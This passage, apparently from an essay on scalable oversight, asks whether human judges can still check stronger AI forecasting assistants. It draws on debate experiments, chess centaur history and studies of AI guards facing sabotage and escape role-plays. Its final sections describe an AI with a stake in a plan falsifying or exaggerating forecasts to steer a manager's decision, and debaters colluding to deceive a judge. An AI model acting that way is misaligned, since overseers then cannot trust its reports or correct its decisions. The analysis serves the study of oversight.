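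Passing on facts works best when the AI's advantage comes from a few facts the judge doesn't know. If the AI forecasts a strike because the drivers' union has called a ballot, telling the manager about the ballot can move her forecast most of the way to the AI's. If the AI forecasts a strike because it has weighed 300 weak signals more accurately than she could, no short list of facts will move her that far. More of a stronger predictor's advantage may come from this kind of weighing. The manager can also check that every fact she is given is true and still not know which facts the AI left out.

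A judge who defers completely, copying the AI's forecasts, improves exactly as fast as the AI does, but copying is still safe only while the AI is honest. If she always moves halfway towards its forecast, the remaining gap between them grows as the AI improves. Deference also becomes more tempting as the AI gets stronger, because the AI is right more often when the two disagree.

The judge could instead check parts of the AI's reasoning. She might look up how often the company's other sites have had strikes, or ask why the AI raised its estimate from 20% to 35%. Suppose the AI's argument has 20 steps, and one contains a serious flaw that she would recognise if she checked it. If she checks five steps at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the flaw. If a stronger AI gives her an argument with 200 steps and one such flaw, checking five steps gives her only a 2.5% chance.

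A second AI could point her to the weakest step. This is the idea behind debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. It can work only if the second AI finds the flaw and the judge can tell which AI is right about it. The second condition is hard to meet in forecasting because many steps are matters of judgement. She can verify that the drivers are angry about the plan, but she cannot look up how many percentage points their anger should add to the forecast.

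### The missing experiment

To find out which of these patterns holds, researchers would need to give the same judges assistants of several strengths. Each judge would forecast some randomly assigned questions alone and others with each assistant. Every assistant would have to be clearly more accurate than the judges and would also forecast all the questions by itself. Researchers could then plot the share of the gap closed against the size of the gap.

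Each assistant would also need a misleading version that tries to move people to a particular false forecast. As in the five-arm test, this would separate judges who copy the assistant from judges who check its reasons. If judges copy, the honest version's share would stay near 100% as the AI improves, but the misleading version would do serious harm at every strength.

The test would need many questions. With the variation between questions assumed earlier, researchers would need about 125 to distinguish the scores of 0.15 and 0.10 in the last row of the table, and about 350 to distinguish 0.10 from 0.07.

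Choosing the assistants is also difficult. Newer models forecast better than older ones, but they may also explain and persuade better, so the gap might explain little of any change in the share. Researchers could avoid this by giving one model different amounts of recent news, but the stronger version's advantage would then be information, which is the easiest kind to pass on. Using both methods would show whether help fails sooner when the AI's advantage comes from reasoning.

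No forecasting study seems to have tested whether help still works when the predictor gets stronger. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* discusses two experiments with assisted forecasters, the trial with the good and bad assistants and Ming's pilot. The trial's two assistants were the same model with different instructions. Ming used models of different strengths, and the gap between people alone and the AI ranged from 7.6 points for Llama to 10.1 for GPT-4o and Gemini, on her scale from 0 to 100. But she reports the assisted people's scores by how they worked with the model, not by which model they had. With 42 people in teams of three split among four models, each model would have only a few teams anyway.

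### What happened in chess

Schoenegger and colleagues warned, by analogy with chess, that the benefits they found might not last. In a 2024 version of their paper, they wrote that people were much stronger than chess computers before 1994, could be the deciding factor in a human-machine team from 1994 to 2004, and were much weaker than computers after that. If forecasting takes a similar course, people's contribution to joint forecasts will be temporary too.

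The dates come from a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books* by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, but he used 1994 to 2004 for the period when he considered matches between people and computers close enough to be interesting. Human-machine teams began to compete during that period and continued after it. In 1998, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers, and an open tournament for such teams, in a format known as freestyle chess, was held in 2005.

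Teams of people and computers dominated that tournament. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop outplayed Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament, and Kasparov attributes their success to their skill in directing the computers' analysis. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that in freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008, human-computer teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines.

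The quality of the moves suggests a smaller advantage. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 chess program to grade 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. The freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 best performances as measured by how often a player chose the program's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the best performances as measured by average error size. Many of the computers that did well on the second measure had played at slower time limits, which may have helped them.

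By 2014 the teams' lead was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) covers the first 18 rounds of a tournament that Nickel directed, in which entrants could play as a team or let a computer play alone. In 96 games against computers playing alone, teams won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. They took 56% of the points, with a 95% interval from just under 50% to 62%, so luck could explain the lead. One private program on powerful hardware was already even with the teams, with four wins each and 22 draws.

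People's role had become narrow, judging by Nickel's list of what they contributed. They decided which lines deserved longer analysis, chose between moves that the computer rated equally, and compared programs that disagreed. They also lost time and made mistakes, such as operating the software wrongly.

Players soon doubted even this contribution. *$20,000 ICUC* (Anderson, carldaman and Ozymandias), an online discussion of a 2017 freestyle tournament, quotes Patrik Schoupal, one of the leading players in 2014, who had concluded that people could no longer suggest anything the computers had not already found. Another contributor thought teams still played slightly better but called the difference negligible. Correspondence chess gives players days for each move and allows them to use computers. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, reports that its strong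 tournaments now regularly end without a single win. He had just become world champion with only two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error.

So people could still improve on a computer's play for perhaps ten years after computers overtook them, which is longer than the dates in Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison suggest. They eventually lost this ability, which is called synergy. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that better play with help is not evidence of synergy. A weak player who copies a strong program plays as well as the program, but her games do not show whether she could keep up in any other way.

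*Modeling the Centaur* suggests one reason why it is harder to add anything to a stronger partner. Its simulated teams combined a program that imitates human players with one that had taught itself, and a third program chose whose move to play. Choosing well could in principle have helped a lot, but when the researchers repeated the experiments with unequal players, it was harder to identify where each had the advantage.

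Forecasting differs from chess in ways that could help or hurt the judge. The manager may know things about her drivers that the AI does not, whereas both chess players see the whole board. Kasparov contrasts chess with poker, where players deal with hidden cards and chance. On the other hand, the manager may have to wait years to learn whether the AI's advice worked, while a chess player finds out within hours. She also cannot replay her decision the way a chess player can test a suggested move by playing out the position.

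Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw. Once both sides have a program that hardly ever makes a mistake, nobody can improve the result, however much they understand. Forecasting also has a limit, because some of what happens is luck that no forecaster can foresee, but nobody knows how close the best AI systems are to it. Until they reach it, a person with the right information could still improve the systems' forecasts.

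### Weaker judges in question answering and debate

Question-answering experiments have come closer to testing the gap, because researchers already have the answers and don't have to wait for outcomes. In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), non-experts chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions, and questions about stories they had too little time to read. They were substantially more accurate than either the model or people working alone, so they closed more than 100% of the gap between unaided people and the model. But the study tested only one assistant, far weaker than current models, so it cannot show what happens as the assistant improves.

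Two debate experiments from 2024 did vary the strength of the AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it, in front of judges who could not see the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

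In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters. Debate clearly beat the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were only more capable. This fits the limit on passing facts to a judge, because a debater can quote the sentence that settles a question about a story, but there may be no such sentence when its advantage comes from better reasoning.

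*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the capability gap more systematically. It paired language models of many strengths in four games without human participants. In each game, one side tried to defeat oversight and the other, the guard, tried to stop it.

| Game | Guard's task | Effect of a stronger opponent | Effect of a stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|
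| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Little change | Guard does better |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Opponent does better | Guard does better, by more |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Opponent does much better | Guard does slightly better |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Little change | Guard does better |

In the debate result, which comes from a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often, probably because both sides became more convincing at once. That looks reassuring, but it also implies that a judge of fixed ability gains little from better debaters. If the AI's own accuracy keeps rising, the share of the gap that the judge closes will fall, as it does in the table when help always has the same value. On one of the other three question sets, even making the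 judge more capable made little difference.

In the sabotage game, stronger models had an advantage because they were more likely to write sabotage that worked. Their working sabotage was no more likely to get past the guard than working sabotage from a weak model. The researchers note that the sabotage was simple and often obvious to people, so this result may not hold for more realistic attacks.

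Much of the encouraging evidence from these games comes from making the guard more capable. A company can replace an AI guard with a better model every few months, but it can't improve a human manager's judgement that quickly. So these results support using AI systems to oversee other AI systems more than they support human judgement with AI help.

### Language models that compare forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) tested whether reading another forecaster's reasons improves forecasts, using language models and no human judge. In groups of three, the models forecast the answers to 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own forecasts.

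The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. In some groups all three models received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
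| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 4% after reading one another's reasons, while copies of the same model did not improve. The one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests (0.017 × 4 = 0.068). The comparison starts from the median of three forecasts, so the gain is in addition to any from simple aggregation.

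Background information did not make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, even though much of it looked relevant to the researchers. They think summarising the material may have removed important details or made the models overconfident. Either problem could also affect a manager who reads an assistant's summary.

These models were also close in ability, and all of them could follow the arguments. The study therefore shows that forecasters with different strengths can learn a little from each other. It does not test whether a much weaker forecaster can learn from a stronger one, or whether she would notice a bad argument.

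### When the assistant has a stake in the answer

The assistants in the forecasting trials had nothing to gain from what people came to believe. Even the bad assistant that Schoenegger and colleagues designed was only told to forecast badly, not to bring about any particular decision. An AI that has proposed the warehouse plan may have something to gain, especially if its training rewarded it for getting plans approved. The more accurate it is on ordinary questions, the more reason the manager has to defer to it, and the less likely she is to catch a false forecast about its own plan.

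The company could give the manager a separate assistant that gains nothing if she approves. This would remove an obvious motive to mislead her, but it could limit how well she can forecast. Suppose the assistant has a Brier score of 0.15. If she copies its forecasts, she closes 62.5% of the gap when the planning AI scores 0.12, but only 31% when a later version scores 0.04. To keep that percentage constant, the company would have to improve the assistant as well, and then it would need reason to trust the stronger assistant.

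A separate assistant is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a judge who is weaker than two AI advisers will almost always accept their answer when they agree and choose one of their answers when they disagree. Suppose two advisers each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 100 questions, but if they always make the same mistakes, they will do so ten times in 100. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

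The company could try to build trust in steps, with an assistant it already trusts checking a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five checks works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would succeed when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91%. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and lower for larger gaps.

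Another answer is to reward the assistant for accuracy on resolved questions. Honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score, but the penalty for a single lie can be tiny. If the AI estimates a 35% chance of a strike and reports 3%, its expected score on that question worsens by (0.35 − 0.03)², or about 0.10. If its reward depends on its average score over 1,000 questions, though, the lie worsens that average by only about 0.0001. An AI trying to get the plan approved might easily accept that penalty. The company could give important forecasts more weight, but it would have to know in advance which ones matter.

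The incentive disappears when nobody observes the outcome. Suppose the AI prefers a rival plan and tells the manager that the single site has a 90% chance of a strike. She rejects the plan, so the company never builds the site and nobody can score the forecast. The AI can therefore avoid a penalty for exaggerating a danger if it exaggerates enough to get the plan rejected.

In theory, the company could restore the incentive by carrying out a random 1% of the plans it would otherwise reject and counting each of their scores 100 times. The AI's expected penalty for a false forecast would then be the same as if the company carried out every plan. This might be practical for small decisions, such as which of two delivery routes to try for a week. But no company would build a warehouse because the plan was picked at random, especially if its manager thought the plan was dangerous.
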